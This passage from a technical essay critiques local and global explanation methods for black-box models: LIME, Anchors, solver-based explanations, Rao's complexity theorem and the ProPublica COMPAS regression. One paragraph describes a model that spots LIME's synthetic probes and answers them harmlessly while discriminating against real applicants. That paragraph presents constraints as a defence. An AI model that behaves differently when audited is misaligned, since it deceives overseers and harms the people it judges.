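The slope and the fidelity of the line (as $R^2$) then depend on $r$:

| Radius $r$ | Slope of the best line | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 0.99 |
| 2.24 ($\sqrt5$) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +2.4 | 0.51 |
| 10 | +57 | 0.83 |

All four lines explain the same model at the same input. A reader would conclude that raising $x$ lowers the output if the radius is 1 and raises it if the radius is 3, and at a radius in between could conclude that $x$ makes no difference. Checking fidelity would rule out the flat line, but many analysts would accept an $R^2$ of 0.83, and the line with that score slopes upward even though the curve's slope at zero is −3.

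The positive slope is not necessarily a mistake. The right width depends on how large a change the applicant has in mind, and LIME has no information about that. If $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, the output falls by about 1.4, and the line for $r = 1$ predicts a fall of 1.2. If $x$ goes from 0 to 3, the output rises by 18, but the same line predicts a fall of 7.2. Weighting by closeness doesn't remove the problem. If the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the slope becomes $3\sigma^2 - 3$, which changes sign at $\sigma = 1$.

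Poyiadzi and colleagues saw the same reversal with a trained network. They used the half-moons dataset, a toy problem with two features and two classes that form interlocking crescents. They drew 2,000 random points from a circle around one input and fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs. The coefficient of one feature was positive in the widest circle and negative in the narrower ones. Fidelity improved as the circle shrank, and both fidelity and the coefficients had almost settled by the two smallest sizes. They then fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a new sample of 200 points, and one coefficient again changed from negative to positive as the radius grew.

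They therefore recommend against fixing a single neighbourhood in advance. A user could hold one of coverage, fidelity and complexity constant and see how the other two change, for example by asking for the most faithful linear model with at most three coefficients at each of several radii. Plotting the network's boundary shows which radius makes sense when there are two features, but this isn't possible for a credit model with 40. The bank could still report the range of radii over which each coefficient keeps its sign. If the coefficient for "debt ratio" changes sign within a plausible range, the applicant should not act on it.

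### Variants who could not exist

Size is only part of the choice, because switching features off at random can produce records of people who could not exist. Shrotri and colleagues use a dataset of clients whom a bank contacted about a savings product. It records the number of earlier contacts, the days since the last one and its outcome. A random variant may combine zero earlier contacts with a last contact nine days ago.

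They explained one prediction with and without a set of consistency constraints. One constraint required the three records of earlier contact to agree, and another required students to be unmarried and under 35. Without the constraints, all three records were among the five most important features. With them, only the days since the last contact remained, and the number of contacts in the current campaign and whether the person had a personal loan replaced the other two. Those two had ranked in the top five because of how the program generated the neighbourhood.

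Artificial variants can also help a dishonest model owner hide discrimination. If a model can detect the variants, it can give them harmless outputs while discriminating against real applicants, and LIME will then describe the harmless behaviour. Shrotri and colleagues cite a 2020 attack on LIME and propose constraints as a defence.

They also treat a local fidelity score as an estimate. They define true fidelity as the rate of agreement over every input that satisfies the constraints. There are usually too many of these inputs to check, so their program samples enough of them to bring the estimate within a chosen percentage of the true value, with a chosen probability. This improves on a score from an arbitrary sample, but the score still covers only the inputs that the constraints allow and depends on the proportions in which the program samples them.

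Maratea and Ferone (2021), in *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models*, add that two runs of LIME on the same person give different explanations, because each run draws new variants. They accept a little variation as normal, but worry more about people near a model's cut-off. The model's outputs are most uncertain and variable there, so a simple surrogate fits them worst, and these people also have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

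Matching the model's outputs also doesn't prove that LIME has picked out the right features. In *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested this with a decision tree, because anyone can read its reasons. They noted which features the tree used to reach a given output, then checked whether the explanation ranked those features highly. They averaged ten explanations per input to reduce the effect of LIME's randomness. They also compared LIME with SHAP, which uses game theory to divide an output among the features, and could not call either superior, because fidelity depended on the combination of model, data and explanation method.

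### Anchor rules

Readers also have to guess where a linear explanation applies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, criticize LIME, their earlier program, for this. They trained a network to judge whether film reviews were positive. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight. A reader who applied that weight to a review containing "not good" would predict the wrong output.

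Anchor rules are an alternative to local models. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and that is enough, with high probability, to produce the same output even if the other features change. The anchor for the film review is the presence of both "not" and "bad". If either word is missing, the rule does not apply, and the reader knows that she has no information from it about the output.

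The definitions rest on a distribution $D$ of perturbed inputs, meaning altered copies of the input $x$. $D(\cdot \mid A)$ is the same distribution restricted to copies that satisfy the rule $A$:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\big[B(z) = B(x)\big], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\big[z \text{ satisfies } A\big]$$

The program looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those that meet

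$$\Pr\big[\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\tau$ is the precision threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The second probability is needed because the program can only estimate precision from samples. $\delta$ is the accepted risk of being wrong about whether the rule reaches the threshold.

The basic search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and adds one condition at a time. For the refused applicant, the candidates might be "debt ratio above 0.4", "no guarantor" and "under 30". Testing each on thousands of copies would be slow, so the program concentrates on those that could still turn out best. In each round it tests one more copy for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and one more for the rival that could plausibly beat it. It stops when the leader is clearly ahead, within a small tolerance, and adds that condition to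 the rule. If it is still unclear whether the rule's precision reaches 0.95, the program tests more copies until it is clear. The search favours short rules, which tend to cover more inputs and are easier to read.

For a model of 400 decision trees on loan data from the Lending Club website, one anchor for "bad loan" was "credit score of 649 or less". For a model of reoffending, an anchor for "re-arrested" was being male, black and unmarried, with one to five earlier offences and a crime that was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that this model would be unfair in bail decisions, so an anchor can expose a fault even though it describes only a small part of a model. However, the Alan Turing Institute notes that the method has to divide continuous quantities such as income into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that it may find no suitable rule if the model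 is very complex or the required precision is too high.

### What the 95% refers to

Suppose the applicant receives the anchor "if the debt ratio is above 0.4, refuse", with 95% precision. If 8,000 applicants have a debt ratio above 0.4 and that precision holds for them, the model may approve 400 of them. These exceptions could all fall in one group, like the mismatches among the self-employed in the first loan example.

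Even researchers sometimes describe a 95% probability as a certainty. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) describes an anchor as a set of conditions that "guarantees the same prediction" for similar inputs that satisfy it, but then gives a formula that allows exceptions.

The bigger problem is that the 95% may not hold for the 8,000. It is measured on perturbed copies. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues make these by holding the rule's conditions fixed and filling in the rest of the row from a validation dataset. Say the bank has 50,000 applicants and its model refuses everyone with a debt ratio above 0.4 unless they have a guarantor. Only 2,000 applicants (4%) have one, but 1,600 of those are among the 8,000 with high debts, because it is mainly people with high debts who need one. If the program keeps the high debt ratio and copies everything else from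 a random applicant, 96% of the copies have no guarantor and are refused. The rule's measured precision is therefore 96%, enough to qualify as an anchor. Among the 8,000 real applicants its precision is only 80%, because the model does not refuse the 1,600 who have guarantors.

Altered copies of texts and images can be even further from real inputs. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) defines the precision of a text anchor as the probability that the output stays the same under random changes that keep the anchor's words. Precision therefore depends on which replacement words the program tends to pick. For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the relevant patches and lay a different picture over the rest. They admit that the results are quite unrealistic, although the method did reveal that a network would confidently recognize a beagle underwater.

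The confidence level applies to each rule separately, so if $\delta$ is 0.05 and the bank issues 1,000 anchors, as many as 50 of them on average could fall short of the threshold even on perturbed copies.

These problems don't come from the definition of precision. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines it for any distribution of inputs, so the bank can use its actual applicants. In the example, a count of past decisions would have revealed the 80%. If very few past applicants satisfy a rule, the count will be too small to show much, but the bank can publish that too.

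### Searching for exceptions by logic

A logical search will find an exception to a rule if one exists, whereas sampling can miss a rare one. The search requires access to the model itself. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used this kind of search on boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees and choose the class with the highest total. They translated the trees into formulas and gave the formulas to a solver, a program that either finds an input meeting a list of requirements or proves that none exists. To test an anchor, the solver looks for an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different output.

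In their small example, a model classifies animals. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor for that decision was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same dataset also meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The model scores the amphibian class by checking for a tail, which the viper has and the toad lacks. The anchor includes no condition on tails.

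They then tested anchors on five larger datasets:

| Dataset | Anchors with at least one exception |
|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% |
| Lending Club loans | 3.0% |
| Reoffending | 99.4% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.4% |
| German credit | 99.7% |

These figures come from a much stricter test than the one anchors are designed to pass. A rule with 99.9% precision fails it, and so does a rule whose only exception is a combination of features that no person has. The table therefore shows that anchors are rarely guarantees, but not how many of them miss the 95% target.

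*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) cites a study that estimated how many inputs satisfy each anchor but get a different output, and reports that the chance of a wrong prediction was significant. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) ran Anchors at its default precision of 0.95 on decision trees, where precision is easier to calculate. The anchors were not both precise and short, whether the researchers sampled inputs from the training data or uniformly. They also often included features that the tree had not used for the input being explained, which is a failure of internal fidelity too.

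### Explanations with a proof, and their price

The same solvers can produce explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues start with all of the input's features as conditions and try to remove them one at a time. After each removal, the solver checks whether the remaining conditions still force the same output on every possible input. If they don't, the removed condition goes back in. The final rule has no exceptions, and removing any of its conditions would create one. For the pit viper, the rule was "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, a tail".

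This rule has six conditions and the anchor had four. Rules that are certain to hold are often longer. Some of the extra conditions may only exclude inputs that never occur, because the solver has to account for every combination of features, even an unrealistic one such as a snake with feathers. A longer rule also tends to cover fewer inputs, so a refused applicant can rely on it completely but learns less from it about other applicants.

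The method can also require a lot of computation. The animal dataset has 17 features, so the method needs at most 17 solver calls, but each call must solve an NP-hard problem, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. Finding the shortest such rule is probably harder still than finding one from which no condition can be removed. For the boosted trees in their tests, Ignatiev and colleagues report running times broadly comparable to those of LIME and Anchors, and they found these models far easier to handle than neural networks.

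The method also requires the model to be written out as formulas, which the bank can do but an applicant or outside auditor who can only submit inputs cannot. Logic-based explanations are therefore most useful for models of moderate size whose owners cooperate or can be compelled to by a regulator.

A middle course is to accept some exceptions but calculate their rate properly. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* does this for single trees. For most inputs, its rules averaged between five and nine conditions, noticeably fewer than the full path through the tree. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) extends logic-based explanation from a model's predictions to its confidence in them.

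### Anchors on newer models

Recent tests use models far too large for the solvers above. In *Beyond Attribution*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested Anchors together with LORE, a 2018 method that fits a small decision tree around an input. LORE can give the applicant a reason ("refused because your debt ratio is above 0.4 and you have no guarantor") and a change that would reverse the outcome ("with a guarantor, you would be approved").

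One of the models was Qwen2.5-VL, which answers questions about images. On 250 yes/no questions, the rules from Anchors had an average precision of 75.4%, and those from LORE had 64.7%. The anchors covered 10.5% of the perturbed inputs. Their precision was far below the usual 95% target, perhaps because the search often found no rule that met the target and returned the best one it had found.

Liu and colleagues blame the standard methods' practice of building conditions from fragments of an image or single words. They used whole objects and topics instead, and had a generative model create the altered copies. The precision of anchors on Qwen2.5-VL rose to 93.1% and their coverage to 21.8%, while LORE's precision rose to 73.2%. The copies now look more like real inputs, which is sensible, but the explanation also depends on the generative model, a second black box.

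They also tested whether people could use the improved anchors. Eighteen graduate students with experience of machine learning saw an image, the label a model had given it and an explanation, then predicted whether the model would give the same label to five altered versions. With the improved anchors, they expected the same label 60% of the time and were right in 72% of those cases. With a list of important objects instead of a rule, they were right in 63.9%. The study is small, but the 28% error rate with the improved anchors counts against Ribeiro and colleagues' claim that anchors virtually guarantee correct understanding.

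### Why local explanations do not add up

A single local explanation covers only one region of the model, so a supervisor might collect thousands of them, hoping that if each is faithful to its own region, together they would describe the whole model.

For the cubic, the most faithful local line at any point is the tangent, with slope $3x^2 - 3$. One common way to combine local explanations is to average them, and the average slope between $-r$ and $r$ is $r^2 - 3$, which is zero at $r = \sqrt3$. Each tangent is correct at its own point, but averaging them makes $x$ appear to have no effect, even though the function depends only on $x$. Averaging the absolute values of the slopes avoids this cancellation but doesn't show whether raising $x$ raises or lowers the output.

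Keeping the tangents separate creates a different problem, because a reader needs to know where to use each one and no single tangent contains that information. At $x = 1$, the tangent at 0 predicts an output of −3 and the tangent at 2 predicts −7, while the true value is −2.

Rules come with their own boundaries, but the boundaries can overlap. Imagine that one anchor for "refuse" and another for "approve" each cover 8,000 real applicants with a precision of exactly 95%. Anyone covered by both is an exception to one of them, and each rule has 400 exceptions, so up to 800 people could hold two valid anchors with opposite predictions. Coverage is a problem too. If no anchor covers more than 4% of applicants, a full description needs at least 25 of them, and more if they overlap. Maratea and Ferone expect the number to grow fastest where a model behaves irregularly, and in the worst case each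 local model would be valid at a single point. (The theorem of 2025 deals with how the complexity of local and global explanations is related.)

To make a collection of local models usable, *ExplainReduce* generates several hundred and picks a handful that work well together, adding at each step the one that most improves the total. This procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement, and in practice it came close to the optimum. The paper tests the method on 12 datasets. On those it shows in detail, five local models were about as faithful on new inputs as the full set of 500, and sometimes more so. On simulated particle collisions, four models were enough to distinguish two kinds of particle, and their coefficients agreed with the known physics.

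So most local explanations are redundant, and people can read fewer of them. The assignment problem remains, because the program's mapping covers only the inputs in its own dataset. For a new input, the researchers find the most similar training case and use its local model. They say this approach has obvious limitations but worked reasonably well.

The income dataset shows how much can depend on this step. A single linear model came within the permitted error of the black box for only about 60% of people, and the set of local models could do so for more. Yet on new people, the single linear model had a lower average error than even the full set of local models. Most likely, a suitable local model often existed, but choosing by the nearest training case led to a different one. A supervisor who receives five short formulas from the bank therefore has only part of the explanation. To apply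 them to a new applicant, she also needs the training cases and a definition of which applicants count as similar.

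## Must a simpler explanation be wrong somewhere? A theorem of 2025

The supervisor with five formulas might hope for a better method that produces a single short explanation correct for everyone. Rudin thinks this is impossible, and Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, quotes her claim that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, tries to prove something similar, measuring simplicity by the length of computer programs. The central theorem is correct but weaker than it looks, and the proofs of several of the stronger results appear to have gaps.

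### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it:

$$K(E) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p,x) = E(x) \text{ for every input } x\,\}$$

Here $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer, $p$ is a program for it and $|p|$ is the program's length. Switching to another computer or programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two.

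If the bank's application form has 40 yes/no questions, there are $2^{40}$ possible sets of answers, or about 1.1 trillion. A program that lists a decision for each set needs about 137 gigabytes, whereas "approve anyone with a guarantor" needs only a line. Most functions have no program much shorter than the full list, because there are only $2^{k+1} - 1$ programs of at most $k$ bits, far fewer than the number of possible functions when $k$ is well below $2^{40}$.

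Rao counts an explanation as readable if its complexity is at most some limit $k$, which represents how much a person can take in. This makes the mathematics possible, but short programs can be very hard to understand. For example, a network might learn chess by playing against itself. A program containing the rules of chess, the training procedure and the random seed would reproduce the network's millions of parameters, but reading it wouldn't teach anyone why the network chooses a particular move. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, are more careful and treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for readability.

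There is also no general way to calculate $K$. Any working program gives an upper limit, but no general method can show that a shorter one doesn't exist. The bank therefore can't look up its model's complexity, however many parameters the model has.

### The theorem and its proof

For a black box $B$, an explanation $E$ and a constant $c$ that depends only on the choice of computer, the complexity gap theorem is:

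$$K(E) < K(B) - c \;\Longrightarrow\; E(x) \neq B(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the explanation $E$ matched the model $B$ on every input. They would then be the same function, so the shortest program for $E$ would also compute $B$. Then $K(B)$ would be at most $K(E)$, which contradicts the assumption that $K(E)$ is smaller.

The proof doesn't need $c$ or any facts about AI or human readers. It shows only that two functions with different complexities are different functions. This rules out a short explanation that matches a truly complex model everywhere. But it guarantees only one input where the explanation and the model differ, and it doesn't show how many others there are or whether they matter.

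This restricts fidelity very little. Suppose the bank's model follows the three-line loan summary on all 1.1 trillion sets of answers except 1,000 arbitrary ones, where it does the opposite. For almost any choice of exceptions, specifying them takes about 31,000 bits, while the summary fits in about 1,000. The model is much more complex than the summary, yet the summary is wrong on fewer than one in a billion possible inputs. But if the 1,000 exceptions are exactly the sets of answers that last year's 1,000 applicants gave, the summary's fidelity on those applicants is 0. The theorem can hold in both cases.

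Rao turns the theorem into a lower bound on the worst-case error over all inputs. The bound is the smallest difference that changing a single output could make. For labels such as "approve" and "refuse", it is 1, which adds nothing to the finding that some applicant gets a different answer. For a model that outputs a probability, it is 0, because a different probability can be arbitrarily close to the model's.

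A simple model can also be hard to summarize. Suppose the bank approves anyone who answers "yes" to an even number of the 40 questions. This rule fits in one line of code, but a decision tree that asks at most 39 questions on each path matches it on exactly half of all inputs, because the answer to any unasked question can change whether the count is even. Kolmogorov complexity measures simplicity across all possible programs, but the tree or list of rules an applicant receives is a much more limited kind of description.

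### From one wrong input to average error

A fidelity score is usually an average, so a result about average error would be more useful than one about a single input. Rao defines $\varepsilon(k)$ as the smallest error that any explanation of complexity at most $k$ can achieve, and argues that $\varepsilon(k) > 0$ whenever $k < K(B)$, for both average and worst-case error.

This claim appears to be false for average error when some inputs never occur. Suppose the bank's model matches the three-line summary for every applicant who could exist. Suppose also that its outputs on impossible records, such as some that TREPAN generates, are so irregular that only a very long program could reproduce them. The model is then far more complex than the summary, but the summary's average error on applicants is 0.

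The proof deals with this case by introducing a second model, which agrees with the first on the inputs that occur and does something simple on the rest. A short program can compute the second model. Rao treats this as a contradiction, arguing that the second model plus a list of corrections would give a shorter description of the first. But the list can be as long as the irregular outputs require, so there is no contradiction. The same problem affects the claim that an explanation with zero error must be as complex as the model. That claim is true only if the explanation has to match the model on every input, including those that never occur.

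This failure helps people who write explanations, since a summary for real applicants can ignore the model's behaviour on impossible ones. A later result in the same paper helps them too. If data with 1,000 features lie on a surface with only 10 dimensions, the complexity of an explanation with a given average error grows with an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000.

### Random functions

Rao gets a much larger error by considering random models. Each model has $n$ yes/no features, and a coin toss decides its output for each of the $2^n$ possible inputs. Rao claims that, with probability at least $1 - 2^{-n}$, every explanation of up to about $2^n - n$ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs.

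The proof first takes one fixed explanation and shows that it matches the random function on three quarters of inputs or more with probability at most $e^{-2^n/8}$. It then multiplies by the number of available explanations, to bound the probability that any of them does this well:

$$2^{k+1} \cdot e^{-2^n/8} \approx 2^{\,k + 1 - 0.18 \times 2^n}$$

This bound is tiny if $k is well below $0.18 \times 2^n$. If $k$ is close to $2^n$, as in the stated theorem, the bound is far above 1 and so proves nothing about the probability. Rao writes that the second factor outweighs the first, which appears to be a slip.

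The theorem also looks false as stated. An explanation can store the correct outputs for the first 60% of inputs and answer "approve" for all the others. It will be right on the stored 60% and on about half of the rest, so its error is about 20%. It needs roughly $0.6 \times 2^n$ bits, well within the limit that was supposed to guarantee an error of at least 25%.

For 20 features, even the smaller limit, $0.18 \times 2^{20}$, is about 189,000 bits, or some 4,000 words of plain text. So for nearly every random function of 20 features, no explanation much shorter than that can match the function on more than three quarters of inputs. The implications for the bank are less clear, because a model that decided by coin toss could not predict who repays, and any regularity that helps it predict may also help someone summarize it. Rao suggests that real systems may behave like random functions in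 some regions of their inputs, which is possible but has to be shown for each system.

### Why local explanations can be simpler

One of the results is that, for a given limit on complexity, the best local explanation is at least as good as the best global one. This is because any global explanation also works as a local one, and its largest error within a neighbourhood can't exceed its largest error overall. In the loan summary, for example, the word "approve" is a complete explanation for applicants with guarantors.

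Rao also estimates how much simpler a local explanation can be. Suppose the features run from 0 to 1 and the model's score changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs. A global explanation can divide the input space into small cells and give one score for each. If $L = 1$ and the permitted error is 0.1, two features need 64 cells, but ten features need $16^{10}$, about 1.1 trillion. This is an upper limit, and a linear model with ten features needs only 11 numbers. A local explanation needs only one score to cover everyone within a distance of 0.1 from a single applicant.

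That last explanation is accurate but nearly useless. It amounts to "people almost identical to you get almost the same score" and mentions no features.

For larger neighbourhoods, Rao claims that complexity still grows only with the logarithm of the radius. The proof describes a program that finds the cell containing an input and returns the right score for that cell. But the program must either store all the scores or compute them with the original model. A large enough neighbourhood covers the whole input space, so if the claim were true, global explanations would be just as simple, which contradicts the paper's argument that their complexity grows exponentially with the number of features. The claim seems justified only for neighbourhoods so small that the score hardly changes within them.

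### The regulatory trilemma

According to Rao, no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-readable explanations and negligible explanation error all at once. A regulator has to limit the models, accept some error or give up on readable explanations.

The argument starts from a limit on the complexity that people can follow. A model with unrestricted capabilities can exceed that limit by any amount, and a readable explanation of it must then have some error. Rao adds that the error stops being negligible as the gap widens, but this step relies on the lower bound described above, which doesn't depend on the size of the gap. The bound is 1 for labels and 0 for probabilities, whether the gap is ten bits or ten million.

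What remains depends on what "negligible" means. If it means the explanation never differs from the model, the trilemma is true, but most of it follows from the definitions. "Unrestricted capabilities" means the model's complexity may exceed the limit, "readable" means the explanation's complexity stays below it, and a function above the limit can't equal one below it. If "negligible" means an error of, say, 1%, the conclusion doesn't follow. The model with 1,000 exceptions could be far above the limit and still have a readable summary that is almost always right.

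The corrected result on random functions supports a better version of the argument. A law that permits every possible model will permit some that no readable summary matches more than 75% of the time, so legislators shouldn't promise short, accurate explanations of every model. Testing can show whether the bank's own model has such an explanation.

A more complex model is also not always more capable. A random function is about as complex as a function can be, but it predicts nothing. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, describes work by Jung and colleagues on whether to release defendants before trial. On a dataset of 165,000 cases, a checklist using only age and previous failures to appear in court performed about as well as random forests (models that combine many decision trees) trained on 64 features. Restricting a model's complexity in that setting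 would reduce performance only slightly.

Rao applies the trilemma to several existing rules, including Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Rao calls this requirement potentially contradictory when combined with a demand for accuracy. The two would conflict if regulators took "interpret" to require a short description that matches the model everywhere, but on an ordinary reading, it requires much less.

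The practical recommendation is better than the theorem behind it. Rao wants regulators to specify the acceptable form of explanation, its maximum complexity and its maximum error on the inputs relevant to a stated purpose. For the bank, that might be "at most ten rules, matching at least 95% of the model's refusals among last year's applicants". The bank can prove that this is feasible by producing such a summary. Failing to find one is some evidence that none exists, but the bank may also have searched badly.

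### A bound that includes performance

Suzuki and Wang repair part of the argument by bringing in how well the model does its job. They prove that four conditions can't all hold: a complex environment, good performance, a readable explanation and complete faithfulness. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is

$$\log(\text{perplexity}) + \text{length of explanation} \;\gtrsim\; \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y \mid X)\big]$$

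Perplexity measures how little probability the model assigns, on average, to the correct output, so a good model has low perplexity. $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output $Y$ from the input $X$. If that length is large on average, either the model performs poorly or the explanation is long.

This is an improvement, because complexity now comes from the task and a good model can't avoid it. But the inequality restricts very little when outputs are short. A loan decision is a single yes or no, which a program of a few bits can produce, so the right-hand side is close to zero. Suzuki and Wang are mainly thinking of text and image generators, whose outputs can take thousands of bits to specify.

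Their definition of complete faithfulness is also very demanding, because the explanation has to let a program compute the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. They conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that policymakers should assume explanations will always be incomplete. Both recommendations are sensible, but they don't show that any particular incomplete explanation is good enough.

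### False in detail and still useful

If every readable explanation of a complex model is wrong somewhere, it may seem that none provides real understanding. Babic and colleagues, writing about health care in 2021, said that explanations fitted after the fact offer only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs their objection as an argument. Explanation models compute a different function from the black box and match it imperfectly. Anything with both faults probably provides no significant understanding. So explanation models don't provide any.

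Fleisher accepts both faults but denies that they rule out understanding, because many successful scientific models have them. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never interacted. The more complicated van der Waals equation accounts for their interactions, but students still learn something true about gases from the simpler law. Biologists who study why vampire bats share food use a model that unrealistically assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. The model isolates the long-term benefit of returning favours, which would be hard to see among the other details of a realistic model.

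Philosophers call deliberate falsehoods of this kind idealizations. Fleisher gives three signs that a falsehood is an idealization and not just a mistake, and finds all of them in LIME:

- It makes the model simple enough to follow. LIME replaces a network with a short weighted sum.
- It flags what makes no difference. The gas law sets the effect of interactions to zero, and LIME gives unimportant features no weight.
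- It focuses on one pattern by setting other real influences aside. LIME considers only small changes to an input, which are the ones an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

These signs are not enough, since a bad model can also be simple. Fleisher also requires an explanation model to be well supported in the way a scientific model is, for example by predicting its target successfully. He concedes that many current explanations may fail this test, because methods such as LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features matter. He concludes only that a false explanation can in principle provide understanding. That seems right, so the complexity gap theorem can't settle the question on its own.

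Páez also defends very simple surrogates, but denies that they are idealizations in either of the usual senses. Scientists introduce some idealizations because the full calculation is too hard for now, and hope to remove them later. But removing the simplifications from a surrogate would give back the black box. Other idealizations keep only the true causes that make a difference, and for a given question there is one correct set of these. There is no single correct surrogate, because several with different features can be equally accurate.

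Páez judges a surrogate by whether it lets a particular user predict the model, use it successfully and change her own situation to get a different decision. Páez had already argued, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, that the purpose of explaining a model is to make it understandable to the people with a stake in it. What a user can do with a surrogate is easier to test than the theoretical virtues of a model, but researchers often skip the test. In a survey that Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a study with users.

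### What the reader has to know

Whether the comparison with science holds depends on the reader. In Fleisher's account, flagging works because a competent user sees at once that the model contains a deliberate falsehood. A physicist knows that gas molecules interact and roughly at which pressures this starts to matter. But a rejected applicant who receives three features from LIME doesn't know how many others the model uses, and nothing in a short list of weights looks deliberately false to her.

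The second and third signs also conflict from her point of view. A feature may be missing from the list because it makes no difference, or because it makes a large difference that the explanation leaves out. In Fleisher's example, an applicant's existing loans would affect the decision only if their number and size changed enormously, so LIME may omit them. If she is about to inherit enough money to pay them all off, she needs to know why they were omitted.

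Mittelstadt and colleagues made much the same point when they argued that a person can trust an approximation only if she knows where it fails. Fleisher thinks their doubts about scientific models and understanding are misplaced. He is right that approximations can provide understanding, but his gas example supports their condition, because he notes that scientists understand the limits of the gas law well. Scientists have also tested that law on many gases over a long time, while a local explanation may have been produced only minutes before the applicant reads it.

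He also sets a stricter condition for explanations that justify a decision. If the bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was too low, her low income must really have caused the refusal. A false explanation isn't enough, even if it helps her predict what the model will do next time.

Páez's proposed test can expose such failures without any theory of idealization. The bank could give its three-line summary to a group of applicants, ask them to predict the model's decisions on new cases, and compare their predictions with the actual decisions. If the summary fails mainly for the self-employed, as in the earlier example, the failure would show up in self-employed applicants' wrong predictions about their own applications.

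## The COMPAS risk score and the regression used to describe it

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) scores a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. The company that sells it keeps the formula secret, so outside researchers can't compare their summaries with the model itself, as the bank in the loan examples could. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica fitted a regression to the scores and concluded that Black defendants got higher scores than comparable white defendants. Three researchers later argued that the regression misdescribed the score, mainly because it assumed the wrong relationship between age and the score.

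### The score and its questionnaire

In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they enter jail. The software turns the answers and the person's criminal record into raw scores, one for reoffending in general and one for violent reoffending. It then compares each raw score with those of a local population to give a number from 1 to 10. COMPAS labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Broward County mainly uses the scores to decide whom to hold before trial.

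The questionnaire has 137 items. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* notes that race is not one of them, although one item asks whether a parent ever went to jail or prison. The dispute is about whether the score differs by race among people with the same age and criminal record, perhaps through items correlated with race.

Many accounts say the COMPAS risk score has 137 inputs. Its developer, Northpointe, now trading as equivant, calls this highly misleading in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, because most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. The violent recidivism score uses at most 26 of them, plus two ages.

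### Two findings from the same data

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 scored before trial, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. For the 7,214 people with two full years of records, they treated a medium or high label as a prediction of reoffending and counted the results:

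| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high label | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low label | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a medium or high label and reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

This finding needs no surrogate. Anyone with the labels and the arrest records can repeat the count without knowing anything about the formula.

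Northpointe rejected the conclusion of racial bias. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* defends the score on the grounds of "predictive parity", which corresponds to the last row of the table: a medium or high label means nearly the same chance of reoffending in both groups. The rows are linked. If $p$ is the share of a group who reoffend, PPV is the percentage in the last row, FPR the one in the first and FNR the one in the second, then

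$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1 - \text{FNR})$$

In this sample, $p$ is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When $p$ differs between groups, an imperfect score that equalizes the last row can't also equalize both of the others. The two sides accept the same counts, but they disagree about which row a fair score should equalize.

The second finding does depend on a surrogate. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the labels of 6,172 defendants to predict whether each label was low or higher. The variables were race, sex, age in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45), number of earlier offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person went on to reoffend. The coefficient for being Black was 0.477 and statistically significant. ProPublica reported that the test "isolated the effect of race" and that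 Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

The 45% is exact only for men aged 25 to 45 who are charged with a felony, have no earlier offences and do not reoffend. For a white man in this group, the regression predicts a 17.9% chance of a medium or high label, and changing only his race raises this to 25.9%, which is 45% more. For a man under 25 who is otherwise the same, the chances are 44.6% and 56.4%, an increase of 27%.

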